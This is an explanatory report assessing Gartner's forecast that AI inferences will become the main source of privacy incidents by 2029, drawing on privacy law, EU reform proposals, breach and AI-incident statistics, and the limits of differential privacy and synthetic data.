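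California's breach law has its own, much shorter definition of personal information, which doesn't mention inferences. A customer in California therefore has rights over what a shop infers about her, but the state doesn't require the shop to tell her or anyone else when it makes the inference.

Colorado comes closer to regulating inference itself. Dickey describes its category of "sensitive data inferences", such as deducing someone's religion from phone coordinates that show a visit to a mosque. A company must delete such an inference within hours unless the person has explicitly consented, and must disclose it to them. The disclosure goes to that person, so it doesn't create a public record that anyone could count.

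### Whether inferences fall outside privacy law

For companies in the EU, a guess about an identifiable person is personal data as soon as the company records it, and generating it already counts as using the data behind it. The Next Web's article on the forecast says the threat "sits outside most privacy law", because the law mostly governs data that companies collect, store and share, and a model's guess is none of these. That is wrong for companies in the EU and for businesses covered by California's law. It would be true of breach law, the part of privacy law that produces most official counts of incidents.

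Dickey points to a more serious gap in rights to see or correct data, which assume that a company knows whom the data is about. In her example, Alice shares health data from a wearable device, and an AI model uses it to find a raised risk of cancer in her postcode. Her neighbour Bob has never used the device, but a company might now target him with adverts or stricter insurance checks. Dickey argues that under most laws he would receive no notice and could not use his rights, because he never dealt with the service and remains unidentified.

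This is convincing as long as the conclusion concerns only the postcode. Once an insurer applies it to Bob's own application, it has linked the risk to a named man, and in the EU he gains the usual rights over his data. The GDPR also generally requires companies to inform people whose data they obtained from someone else. So Bob's difficulty is mostly practical, because he has to suspect that the inference exists before he can ask about it.

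Privacy laws are harder to apply to people acting privately. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, and California's law applies only to businesses. A man who asks a language model to work out from his sister's messages whether she is pregnant probably breaks neither law, although she may mind much more than the shop's customer would. The GDPR exemption usually won't protect him if he publishes the answer. The law does cover criminals who infer someone's illness to defraud them, but it is unlikely to deter them.

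### A right to reasonable inferences

Some scholars think that protecting inferences as personal data is still too weak. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), by Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, is the best-known case for this view. It argues that European law gives people plenty of control over the data used to profile them but little over the conclusions drawn from that data, even though the conclusions usually cause the harm.

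Their evidence included a 2014 Court of Justice ruling on applicants for Dutch residence permits who wanted to see the legal analysis in their files. The Court ruled that the facts about them in the analysis were personal data but the analysis itself was not, because data protection law isn't meant to help people check whether officials reasoned correctly. By that logic, a customer can correct a purchase that the shop recorded wrongly, but she may have no way to challenge the shop's inference that she is pregnant.

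Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a new right for "high-risk" inferences. These are inferences that invade privacy or damage reputation, and that are hard to verify, because they are predictions or opinions, yet feed into important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to justify three things:

1. why this data is an acceptable basis for this kind of inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision in question;
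3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person affected could then challenge the inference afterwards, for example by supplying further information.

The pregnancy case shows what the right would add to a rule that required only accuracy. One correct guess doesn't prove that the software is reliable, but even if testing did, and the shop passed the third test, it might still fail the first if a regulator decided that shops should not deduce pregnancies from groceries at all. But the shop's guess probably wouldn't count as high-risk in the first place, since sending a pram advert is a minor decision and a pregnancy is eventually easy to verify. An employer's guess about the same woman would be much more likely to count.

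One objection is that the first two tests depend on the word "acceptable", which gives companies little idea of what they may do. The GDPR already requires companies to process data fairly, for a stated purpose and with reasonable accuracy, and a regulator who thought the shop's guess unacceptable could use those rules today. On this view, the new right would add paperwork and threaten trade secrets without fixing the real problem, which is weak enforcement.

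The Court of Justice has strengthened this objection since 2019. In *SCHUFA* (2023), it ruled that a German credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a person's credit score, if lenders rely heavily on that score. The person can then use the GDPR's safeguards against the score itself, without waiting for a lender to refuse them. This gives people some of the protection that Wachter and Mittelstadt wanted.

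Their strongest answer is that the existing rules mostly operate after a complaint, and people don't complain about inferences they have never heard of. Requiring companies to justify high-risk inferences in advance would at least create a written record of them. That record would also help anyone checking Gartner's forecast, although it would show what companies planned to infer and not how often those inferences went wrong.

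### The cancer survivor's insurance

KC and colleagues argue that some inferences cause harm even though every step towards them is lawful. They draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, in which privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that fit the setting where someone shared it. For instance, a patient expects her doctor to pass her test results to a specialist but not to her employer.

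An example about life insurance has two versions. In the simpler one, a person, X, mentions to a chatbot that they have terminal cancer, much as they might tell a friend. X later applies for life insurance. The insurer's AI has access to the chatbot's underlying model or memory and recommends refusing the application, though nobody at the insurer reads the conversation.

KC and colleagues offer this as harm without verbatim disclosure, but it is a weak example of harm without *any* disclosure. If the insurer's system can draw on the chatbot's memory, one company has made X's health data available to another, which the GDPR counts as processing that needs a legal basis. If nobody had authorised the access, it would probably also be a breach. Existing law covers this version, although proving it might be difficult.

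The second version is much harder. X has survived cancer and lives in a country where survivors are entitled not to declare a past diagnosis to an insurer. The harm then develops in three steps:

1. X tells a chatbot about the fear that the cancer will return. X has switched on the chatbot's memory, so it keeps a note.
2. X later asks the chatbot for help with an insurance questionnaire. The draft answers never mention cancer, but they refer to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break.
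3. X submits the answers. The insurer's software has no access to the chatbot, but it rates X as a higher risk and the premium goes up.

The two companies exchange information only through X, who chose to use the memory and sent the form. Yet information that X shared for comfort has raised the price of a policy, and a law meant to prevent that has failed.

KC and colleagues call such a harm *compositional* when each step is lawful on its own, each step is necessary for the harm, and the whole chain takes information out of its original setting in a way that breaks that setting's norms or a law protecting the information, with a real effect on the person. They contrast this with ordinary accumulated risk, such as that from two badly secured systems, where an inspector can see the fault in each. In the insurance case, inspectors checking each system separately would find that the chatbot stored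 the note securely and that the insurer used only what the applicant had supplied.

The conditions partly conflict. If national law forbids insurers to use indirect signs of a past cancer, then the third step was unlawful and the first condition fails. If it forbids only direct questions about the diagnosis, then all three steps may be lawful, but it is less clear that the insurer has broken any rule. KC and colleagues recognise this objection and reply that even if the insurer did break the law, it did so unknowingly, and only someone who reconstructed the whole chain would find out. They also think the chatbot did not break the law at the second step by reusing the note for a new purpose, because its stated purpose was personalised assistance, which includes filling in a form.

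Their reply shifts the argument from whether the harm is legal to whether anyone can see it, and the example is persuasive on that second point. There was no breach under the GDPR, because no security failed. The case probably does meet the OECD's definition of an incident, since AI systems together led to the loss of a legal protection. The AI Act might also require a report, because it classes insurance software as high-risk. To file one, though, the software's maker would have to know that the phrase "health-related" came from a chatbot's memory of a cancer. X sees only a higher premium, and any complaint would lead back to words that X submitted.

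KC and colleagues invented the example, so it isn't evidence that such cases are common. But it shows that a count based on company reports could miss a harm even if every company reported honestly.

### What the EU may change

The EU is revising its definition of personal data and its rules on reporting breaches. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the bloc's digital rules. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to it.

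The Commission wanted to specify that information about someone is not personal data for a company that cannot identify that person, even if another company can. Under that rule, an advertising firm that knows people only by code numbers could infer that person 48213 is pregnant and argue that the GDPR doesn't apply. The argument would depend on what means of identification the firm is reasonably likely to use. The firm would find it harder to claim it has no such means because AI agents can identify some anonymous people for a few dollars.

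The Council of the EU rejected the change. Its *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' position on 21 October, and White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that this position keeps the present definition. Rudl (2026) writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Council only appears to have left the definition alone, because it also wants new rules on pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) that would make it easier to train AI on pseudonymised data.

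The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an earlier draft from June, would let AI developers keep sensitive data that ended up in a model by accident if they couldn't reasonably remove it, provided they stopped the model from using it to produce outputs. The exemption would not cover sensitive data that people give a system once it is in use, or processing for which the sensitive data is necessary, so a shop that sets out to discover pregnancies probably couldn't rely on it.

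The governments were due to approve their position at the end of June, but AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* reports that eight of them, led by Germany, asked for more time. The table compares the proposals on the two points that matter most here.

| | Definition of personal data | Breaches to report to the regulator | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current GDPR | Information relating to an identified or identifiable person | All, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours |
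| Commission | Depends on whether the holder can identify the person | Only those likely to cause a high risk | 96 hours |
| Council | Unchanged | Only those likely to cause a high risk (June draft) | 96 hours (June draft) |
| Parliament | No agreed position yet | No agreed position yet | No agreed position yet |

The Commission's higher threshold would match the existing one for notifying the people affected. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting*, calls this a significant change because the present threshold is relatively low. The Council's June draft adopted the higher threshold and the longer deadline. After the October agreement, Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reported that the Council still wanted longer deadlines and a change in which breaches companies must report.

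The EU's data protection authorities support the proposed threshold and deadline but oppose changing the definition of personal data, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. Parliament may be less supportive. Tar's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* (2026) described a draft from its civil liberties committee that would delete several of the proposed relaxations of the GDPR. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reported that a later joint draft with the industry committee largely kept the civil liberties committee's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it negotiate with the Council. The current 72-hour deadline and lower threshold remain in force until those negotiations finish.

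None of these proposals would make an inference reportable as a breach. The higher threshold would reduce the number of reported exposures, which would affect any comparison between exposures and inferences. Under the June draft, companies would still have to record the breaches they didn't report, but most of that information would not be public.

AI inference could still influence which exposures companies report. To decide whether a breach is likely to cause a high risk, a company has to consider how it could harm the people whose data was exposed. Thomas Helbing's list of recognised harms includes discrimination and the unauthorised reversal of pseudonymisation, a form of re-identification. A shop that lost a list of purchases filed under customer numbers might reasonably have called the risk low ten years ago, but today it would have to consider whether someone could use a language model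 to identify the customers and infer which of them are pregnant.

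## Whether inferences could outnumber exposures by 2029

European regulators received an average of 443 reports of personal data breaches a day in the year to 27 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). This was 22 per cent more than the previous year's average of 363, after several years with little change. For Gartner's forecast to come true, AI inferences have to cause more privacy incidents than exposures like these by 2029.

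Europe records 443 breaches a day, or about 162,000 a year. This is an estimate for the EU, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and the UK. Some countries publish no statistics, and many supplied figures for only part of the year, which the law firm DLA Piper extrapolated to the full year. The firm is unsure what caused the rise. It suggests that cyber-attacks increased, but also that press attention and new EU reporting laws made companies more willing to report breaches, which would raise the count even if breaches had not become more common.

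The American figures come from the Identity Theft Resource Center, a non-profit that helps victims of identity theft. It tracks "compromises", which can be breaches, accidental exposures or leaks of data stolen earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Data Breaches Hit Record High but Victim Numbers Decline*. All three are exposures. The table combines the centre's annual report for 2025 with its figures for this year, from *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace for Record* (2026).

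| Period | US compromises | Victim notices |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3,152 | 1,367 million |
| 2025 | 3,321 | 297.5 million |
| First half of 2026 | 1,803 | 471.2 million |

The number of compromises changes slowly, but the number of victim notices depends on a few very large breaches. A breach at the education platform Canvas accounts for 275 million of this year's notices, or 58 per cent. That figure includes every reported victim, and the centre has not confirmed how many live in the United States.

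Europe's annual count is about 49 times the American one, but this ratio doesn't measure relative security, because European companies must report even small mishaps while American breach laws are narrower. The number that inferences would have to exceed therefore depends heavily on whose records one uses. It is about 3,600 a year in the United States at the present pace, or 162,000 in Europe.

### What the registers record about inferences

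None of those counts covers inferences made without a breach. The best-known public database of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database, collects reports of all kinds of harm from AI. Software has sorted 988 of its incidents by type and put 76, about 8 per cent, under privacy and security.

Some of those 76 concern security holes in AI systems. The rest fall into a single category for "obtaining, leaking, or correctly inferring sensitive information", so the number of inferences can't be determined. One entry, from 2019, concerns people whose personal data was in the training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The category also excludes wrong guesses, which Gartner seems to want counted. Even if all 76 were inferences, they would match only about four hours of breach reports to European regulators.

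The privacy label is a poor guide to what happened in more recent entries. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026 and groups 12 of them under privacy, identity, reputation and the misuse of synthetic media. None of the 12 appears, from its title, to involve an AI system inferring a private fact. They include a fake image that misled people searching for an escaped wolf in South Korea and a false poster announcing an actor's death.

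The cases closest to inferences are listed under other headings. In one, hiring software allegedly scored job applicants in secret. In two others, police in Maryland and Florida reportedly arrested the wrong person after relying on a mistaken re-identification by facial recognition.

An earlier study suggests that privacy labels miss many cases. In *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (2023), Lee, Yang and colleagues used the volunteer-run collection that Hadan and colleagues later drew on. They confirmed a privacy risk from AI in 310 of the 364 cases labelled as privacy issues. They also checked 69 of the 685 cases without the label and found a privacy risk in 11. If the other unlabelled cases were similar, about 110 of the 685 had a privacy risk, so the label missed roughly a quarter of all cases with one.

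The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger because software compiles it from news reports. It held about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026, up from 14,731 in early May. That is about 22 more a day, although some additions may describe older events. The total covers every kind of AI harm, as well as warnings about harm that has not happened. The monitor has a label for privacy but none for inference.

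Some of its entries do describe inferences. In September, researchers showed that AI assistants could exploit a flaw in voting equipment in the US state of Georgia to match voters to their ballots. Another entry, the OECD's *Medical AI Models Expose Privacy Risks for Vulnerable Patients* (2026), covers a study of membership inference on patients' records. Both entries describe demonstrations by researchers, and neither identifies a voter or patient whose secret an attacker discovered.

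These databases also depend on what journalists notice. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says the monitor probably covers only a subset of incidents. Atherton, an editor of the AI Incident Database, told TIME that all the world's reporting is "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI.

A single editor's searches can change the number of recorded incidents. About 15 of the 148 new incidents come from Kosovo, because Atherton searched back through local coverage after reading about fake election videos there. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. An editor who searched as hard for AI inferences could multiply the recorded number within months, even if companies and criminals behaved as before. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the standardised data needed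 to track privacy over time does not exist.

### How large the gap is

If European breach reports kept growing by 22 per cent a year, the count *n* years after January 2026 would be

443 × 365 × 1.22ⁿ.

This gives about 294,000 for the year to January 2029 and about 358,000 for the year to January 2030. Inferences would have to exceed the first figure if "by 2029" means before that year begins, and the second if it means by the end of that year. Growth could easily slow, since the count barely changed for several years before this rise. If growth stopped altogether, inferences would still have to exceed 162,000 a year plus all the privacy incidents that are neither inferences nor exposures.

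Recorded AI incidents are growing faster than breaches, but there are far fewer of them. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. If that growth rate held, the database would record about 2,100 in 2029. That is fewer than the breach reports Europe's regulators now receive in five days, and fewer than the American count of compromises, which is much lower than Europe's. Most of the 2,100 would also be deepfakes, scams, car crashes and other events that have nothing to do with inference.

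The OECD's figures support the same conclusion. Its monitor adds 22 entries a day from around the world, or about 8,000 a year. Even if every entry were a harmful inference, the annual number would have to grow twentyfold to match the number of breaches now reported in Europe each year.

The EU may soon require companies to report only high-risk breaches, which could narrow the gap by reducing the number of exposures reported. DLA Piper notes that regulators "have been inundated" with reports. Nobody knows how many reports the change would eliminate, but if it eliminated nine in ten, Europe would still record about 16,000 a year, twice the number of entries of every kind that the OECD's monitor adds worldwide.

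Recorded inferences will almost certainly not outnumber recorded exposures by 2029. They could do so only if regulators created a new duty to report inferences and companies complied with it on a huge scale within three years.

### Breaches carried out with AI

AI plays a growing part in ordinary data theft, which a careless reader of breach statistics could mistake for evidence that Gartner was right. IBM (2026) published a study of 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Attackers had used AI in one in four of the malicious breaches, a share 56 per cent higher than the year before.

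In most of these attacks, AI helped the thieves get in. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that 45 per cent of the attacks used AI for social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and 19 per cent used malicious software that AI had written. The thefts that follow are still exposures, because the AI has inferred nothing about the victims.

If the share of breaches that involve AI kept growing by 56 per cent a year, it would rise from 25 to 39 per cent in one year and to 61 per cent in two. Headlines could therefore attribute most data breaches to AI well before 2029. Exposures would still be the main problem, and AI would have made them easier to cause, even though the headlines would sound much like Gartner's forecast.

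IBM also found that the share of organisations reporting an attack on their own AI systems rose from 13 to 21 per cent, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The most common causes were familiar weaknesses, such as faulty plug-ins and badly configured cloud storage.

Model inversion attacks on AI systems come closer to what Gartner describes. Attackers study a model's answers to infer or reconstruct the sensitive data used to train it, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). These attacks cost victims an average of $6.07 million, but IBM's article doesn't report how many occurred. They are also hard to classify, because the attacker uses inference but the result may be a record that the company already held, and losing such a record is normally an exposure.

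IBM's study includes only organisations that had a breach, so it could not test the forecast even if it counted inversion attacks separately. The sample would exclude a retailer that secretly marked a million customers as ill but never lost a file.

### Events, people or single inferences

The comparison so far has counted events. Other units give very different answers.

| Unit | Exposures | AI inferences | Would inferences be the majority? |
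|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded events | About 162,000 a year in Europe | No separate count, but very few | No |
| People affected | About 471 million US victim notices in six months | Perhaps nearly everyone online, if advertising profiles count | It depends on which profiles count |
| Single facts | Several for each notice | Possibly hundreds of billions a year | Probably, and already |

Counting people instead of events would reflect that a breach affecting ten million people matters more than one affecting ten. However, victim notices can count the same person more than once. The US total for six months exceeds the country's population, so many people must have received several. If each person counts only once, neither the inference total nor the exposure total can exceed the population, and within a few years nearly every adult might be included in both.

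A better method would count each person once for every company that exposed or inferred something about them. At this year's pace, the American total for exposures would be about 940 million. Ten hypothetical companies that each profiled 100 million people would produce a billion cases of inference. Advertising on this scale is ordinary. Lee, Yang and colleagues note that adverts based on interests inferred from people's online behaviour support a multi-trillion-dollar industry.

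Counting single inferences tilts the result much further. Suppose advertising software infers ten traits for each of 250 million people and updates them every day. It would make

250 million × 10 × 365 ≈ 910 billion

inferences a year. To be fair to the other side, each victim notice should also count as several exposed facts, such as a name, an address and a date of birth. With ten facts per notice, exposures would come to about 9.4 billion. Inferences would then be ahead if only a little over 1 in 100 of them counted as a privacy incident.

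On this last count, the forecast was probably already true when Gartner made it. It may even have been true ten years earlier, since advertisers were guessing people's interests long before ChatGPT. The forecast is most likely to be true on this count, but if inferences were already the majority, that would not be the "fundamental shift underway" that Gartner describes.

The most useful measure would be the number of people treated worse because of an AI inference, such as those refused a loan or targeted by a scam. It would exclude the billions of trivial guesses about who likes football and give proper weight to a company that misjudges a million customers. By that measure, inferences could conceivably harm more people than exposures by 2029, but nobody collects the figures, and most victims never learn of the inference.

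### Whether organisations hold less personal data

Gartner gives no figures for its claim that organisations are storing less personal data. Privacy law encourages them to store less, and deleting old files saves money, but collecting data to train and run AI systems increases the amount they hold.

Two cases that DLA Piper describes show how organisations can keep data longer than they should. The Dutch regulator fined a credit reference agency €2.7 million for several violations, and also criticised it for largely following outdated industry guidelines that allowed long storage periods. A court in Dresden, Germany, considered a company whose contract with an IT supplier had ended in 2019. The supplier twice announced, almost a year apart, that it would delete the company's data, but confirmed the deletion only in early 2023, after a breach. These cases reveal little about the general trend,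 because cases that reach regulators and courts involve organisations that did something wrong, but they do show that a deletion policy is poor evidence that data has been deleted.

Even if Gartner is right about storage, breaches can keep rising. The number of reports is roughly

organisations holding data × breaches per organisation × share of breaches reported.

This formula does not include how much data each organisation holds. A company that deletes 90% of its customer records will still report one breach if thieves take the rest. Storing less data reduces the number of people affected by a breach, but it reduces the number of breaches only if it makes the company a less attractive target or leaves it with no data whose theft would be reported.

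The two trends can cancel out in the number of people affected. If every organisation held 20 per cent fewer records while breaches rose by 22 per cent, the number of exposed records would be about 98 per cent of what it was before (0.8 × 1.22).

In the United States, data compromises rose by 5 per cent in 2025, while victim notices fell by more than three quarters. The fall probably does not support Gartner's forecast, because the Identity Theft Resource Center attributes it to the absence of giant breaches like those of 2024. Notices in the first half of 2026 then exceeded the total for all of 2025, which would be odd if companies had cut the data they held by anything like three quarters.

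Companies may also store less data themselves by handing it to suppliers, which moves the risk and can concentrate it. In the first half of 2026, 38 attacks on suppliers affected 206 organisations, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center. A business with almost no customer files on its own computers can still have to tell its customers about a breach at a supplier.

Gartner's argument also does not account for thieves' use of AI. The centre counted 14 attacks through previously unknown software flaws in six months, compared with 17 in all of 2025, and attributes the rise partly to AI tools that find such flaws faster than people can. IBM says that AI is making attacks faster and cheaper. If AI makes both inference and theft easier, progress in AI alone does not show which will grow faster.

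### How other Gartner forecasts compare

Some of Gartner's forecasts are much easier to check than this one. Gartner (2026) forecast in April that by 2028, 25 per cent of companies' generative AI applications would have at least five minor security incidents a year, up from 9 per cent in 2025. It also expected the share with at least one major incident a year to rise from 3 per cent in 2025 to 15 per cent by 2029. Each forecast has a starting point, a unit and a threshold, so someone with a comparable sample of applications could check in a few years whether the shares had risen as predicted.

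In an older forecast, Gartner (2025) said that by 2026, companies using its recommended type of controls for AI trust, risk and security would consume at least 50 per cent less "inaccurate or illegitimate information". That deadline has arrived or is weeks away, depending on the meaning of "by". To check the forecast, someone would have to measure how much false information companies relied on with and without the controls, and allow for the likelihood that companies buying them were more careful to begin with.

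In the same release, Gartner forecast that improper use of generative AI across borders would cause more than 40 per cent of AI-related data breaches by 2027. IBM's figures on attacks against AI systems can't be used to check this forecast, because they sort causes by technical weakness, such as a faulty plug-in, which may or may not involve another country.

A forecaster earns trust by making predictions that could turn out wrong and then getting most of them right. The forecasts about false information and cross-border misuse can't add much to such a record, and the more precise ones from April are not yet due. So none of the four should raise or lower confidence in the forecast about inferences.

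### A rule for scoring the forecast

Someone could use the rule below to score Gartner's forecast at the end of 2029. It counts events, because counting single inferences would make the forecast true from the start. It uses European records because they include small exposures as well as large ones.

1. *Period.* Count incidents that someone reported or made public between 1 January and 31 December 2029, whenever they happened. Companies in IBM's study took 247 days on average to identify and contain a breach, so a count by date of occurrence would have to wait until well into 2030.
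2. *Exposures.* Use the number of personal data breaches that organisations reported to regulators in the countries DLA Piper covers. Its survey comes out each January, so the scorer could confirm a provisional result within weeks.
3. *Inferences.* Count cases in which a regulator, a court, a company or a news organisation documented that an AI system drew a private conclusion about a real person in those countries, and that this broke the law or harmed the person. The conclusion may be wrong, but it must not appear in any of the system's sources. Laboratory demonstrations don't count.
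4. *Other incidents.* Count documented privacy violations that involve neither, such as collecting data without permission.
5. *Unit.* Treat one organisation's or person's use of one system for one purpose as a single event, however many people it affects.
6. *Mixed cases.* If thieves steal data and then use AI to infer more from it, count the case first as an exposure and then, in a second calculation, as an inference. If the two calculations give different verdicts, the forecast is unresolved.
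7. *Verdict.* The forecast is true if inferences make up more than half of all the incidents, and false otherwise.

By this rule, the forecast's claim would clearly have been false for the year to January 2026. Europe had about 162,000 exposures, at least 20 times the number of AI incidents and hazards of every kind that the OECD's monitor records worldwide in a year.

Gartner could fairly object that the rule counts against its forecast when the incidents it predicts go unreported. Regulators could partly answer this objection by auditing a random sample of organisations for both unreported breaches and harmful inferences. Their estimate should then replace the reported counts.

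Suppose inspectors examined 1,000 organisations and found that 60 had suffered an exposure during the year and 90 had made harmful inferences. The difference of 3 percentage points would exceed the sampling error of about 2.3 points, so the inspectors could be fairly confident that harmful inferences were more common. With one event per organisation in each group, the forecast would hold in this sample as long as they found fewer than 30 incidents of other kinds. The audit would still miss criminals and stalkers, because they wouldn't agree to be inspected.

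## What the recommended protections can and cannot do

Companies can act against AI inferences now, however the forecast turns out, and Gartner makes five recommendations to their security and privacy chiefs:

1. *Make AI governance part of the privacy programme.* Design AI systems with privacy in mind, and regularly test them for bias, for overfitting (matching the training examples too closely) and for inferences nobody intended.
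2. *Use privacy-enhancing technologies*, such as differential privacy and synthetic data.
3. *Collect less personal data, restrict access to it and delete it on time.*
4. *Watch for inference attacks*, using monitoring, software that flags unusual activity, and planning exercises.
5. *Be open and keep people in charge.* Write down what AI systems may and may not infer, audit them, and have a person check inferences before anyone acts on sensitive data.

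The fourth recommendation, monitoring, fits badly with Gartner's warning that inference attacks often evade detection. Monitoring may catch an account that sends a company's database thousands of similar queries, but not someone who copies public posts into a model on their own computer.

Gartner also expects that by 2028 companies will spend as much on data integrity (keeping data accurate and unaltered) as on data confidentiality (keeping it from people who shouldn't see it). Gartner gives no figure for either budget today, so outsiders can't tell how far integrity spending would have to rise. Many costs also serve both purposes. A password, for example, stops an intruder from reading or changing a file. Spending on integrity would help mainly against wrong inferences, since a correct inference can still reveal a secret.

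### Differential privacy

Even when only totals are published, they can reveal facts about one person. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) gives the example of asking a medical database how many patients have the sickle-cell trait and how many patients not named X have it. If the answers are, say, 412 and 411, Mr X has the trait.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the answers. In a common method, the noise added to a count is typically about 1/ε, where the data holder chooses ε (epsilon). At ε = 0.1, the database might return 405 and 418. The difference now reveals almost nothing about Mr X, but a researcher can still see that roughly 400 patients have the trait.

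The formal requirement is

Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) in *S*].

*D* is a set of records, and *D*′ is the same set with one person's records added or removed. *M* is the computation that produces the published result, including its noise. *S* is any group of possible results, such as "a count above 410". Pr means probability, and e is the constant, about 2.718. The inequality must hold for every such pair of data sets, in either order, so one person's participation can't make any result much more or much less likely. Many systems use a looser version that adds a tiny number, δ, to the right-hand side, which lets the guarantee fail in rare cases.

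At ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.7. If a patient would face a 2 per cent chance of a higher insurance premium from results published without her data, including her data could raise that chance to at most 5.4 per cent.

The guarantee also limits membership inference, the attack that could reveal who attended an HIV clinic. In *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020) consider a test that wrongly labels as included 5 per cent of the people whose records weren't used. At ε = 1, the test can correctly label at most 13.6 per cent of the people whose records were used. At ε = 3, that limit reaches 100 per cent, so the guarantee no longer restricts this test.

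Yet *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu et al., 2025), a guide written mostly by Google researchers, calls ε values below 10 reasonable and those below 1 strong. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000. Real attacks are usually much weaker than the worst case the formula covers, and the guide tells companies to test their systems against realistic attacks. Still, a company that advertises differential privacy without stating its ε has promised very little. NIST has published guidelines for judging such claims, because a lack of standards makes it hard to check a seller's claim that re-identification is impossible.

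Repeated analyses can weaken differential privacy's guarantee because their ε values add up. Ten analyses at ε = 0.1 together guarantee only ε = 1. The guarantee may also cover single actions instead of whole people, as it did when Facebook gave researchers counts of what its users had clicked and shared. According to Kifer and colleagues, ε = 0.001 per action gives someone who took 1,000 actions slightly less protection than ε = 1 for the whole person. Someone who took 3,000 actions gets slightly less protection than ε = 3 would give.

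Within these limits, differential privacy works well against re-identification. The Netflix attack succeeded because Netflix had published each subscriber's ratings. Dwork and Roth explain that if a company releases only differentially private results, outside information such as public film reviews helps an attacker no more against people in the data than against people outside it.

### Why it does not stop inferences from general patterns

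Differential privacy lets people learn general patterns, which anyone can then apply to a particular person. In Dwork and Roth's example, a medical study shows that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer that reads it raises the premium of a man it knows smokes. The study would have reached the same conclusion without him, so by the standard of differential privacy it leaked nothing about him, even if he took part.

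*Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) applies the example to a smoker born after 1980. The first statistics linking cigarettes to death from lung cancer came out in 1954, so they can't have included this smoker's data, but the smoker may still pay more for insurance because of them. Only suppressing the finding would have prevented that. *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024) concludes that a strict ban on learning anything new about anyone would rule out essentially every useful data release.

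AI systems guess private traits much as the insurer does. Kifer and colleagues point out that researchers could use differential privacy to learn how Facebook "Likes" correlate with sexual orientation or religion, then apply the result to anyone whose Likes are public. A language model trained with differential privacy would still learn that people drink karak in the Gulf, because thousands of people have written about it. It could then guess where someone lives from a single post that mentions karak.

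Researchers disagree about whether such guesses violate privacy. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) notes that some privacy researchers think they don't, and looks for cases where a data release reveals more about people *because* their records went into it. This view has the advantage of not treating every medical study as an attack on the people it describes. But a woman who loses a promotion because her employer used software to guess that she was pregnant has little reason to care whether her records helped train it.

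The philosopher Mühlhoff offers a compromise, which Templ, Thees and Müller (2026), in *RAPID*, cite with approval. On his account, someone violates a person's privacy by estimating sensitive information about them against their will, if the estimate leads to different treatment that affects their wellbeing or freedom. The wrong then lies in what the insurer or employer does, not in the study. This is closer to Gartner's concern, and it means that differential privacy mostly defends against a different problem. Gartner recommends these technologies for reducing the risk of re-identification and doesn't claim that they stop AI from inferring traits.

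*What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024) suggests combining differential privacy with other technologies or with rules on how people may use data. Encryption can hide the records during a calculation, but it doesn't limit what people can infer from the published result.

### Synthetic data

Synthetic data consists of invented records that resemble real ones. A hospital might train a model on its patients' records and use it to generate 10,000 imaginary patients, with ages, illnesses and medicines combined in realistic ways. Researchers can study these patients without seeing a real file. Anyone who steals the data gets no real patient's record unless the model has copied one.

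Models that generate synthetic data sometimes memorise real records and reproduce them almost unchanged, which is why Ponomareva and colleagues call it a dangerous misconception that synthetic data is private by nature. The method in *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026) replaces synthetic records that are too close to a real one. A hospital can also generate the data with differential privacy, and researchers can then analyse it as often as they like without weakening the privacy guarantee.

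Neither remedy removes the general patterns, which are the reason for making synthetic data. To measure the data's quality, researchers often train a prediction program on the invented records and test it on real people's records. They measure the risk of attribute inference in almost the same way, with a sensitive trait as the target, so a high score that would indicate useful data in the first test indicates a privacy risk in the second. A hospital can reduce this conflict by leaving out sensitive traits that researchers don't need, but cancer researchers need records that show who has cancer.

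Templ and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a realistic simulated population based on a European survey of incomes and living conditions. They made a synthetic copy, trained a program only on the copy, and then gave the program ordinary facts about the people in the original. It predicted marital status correctly for 82 per cent of them, and many of its income estimates were close.

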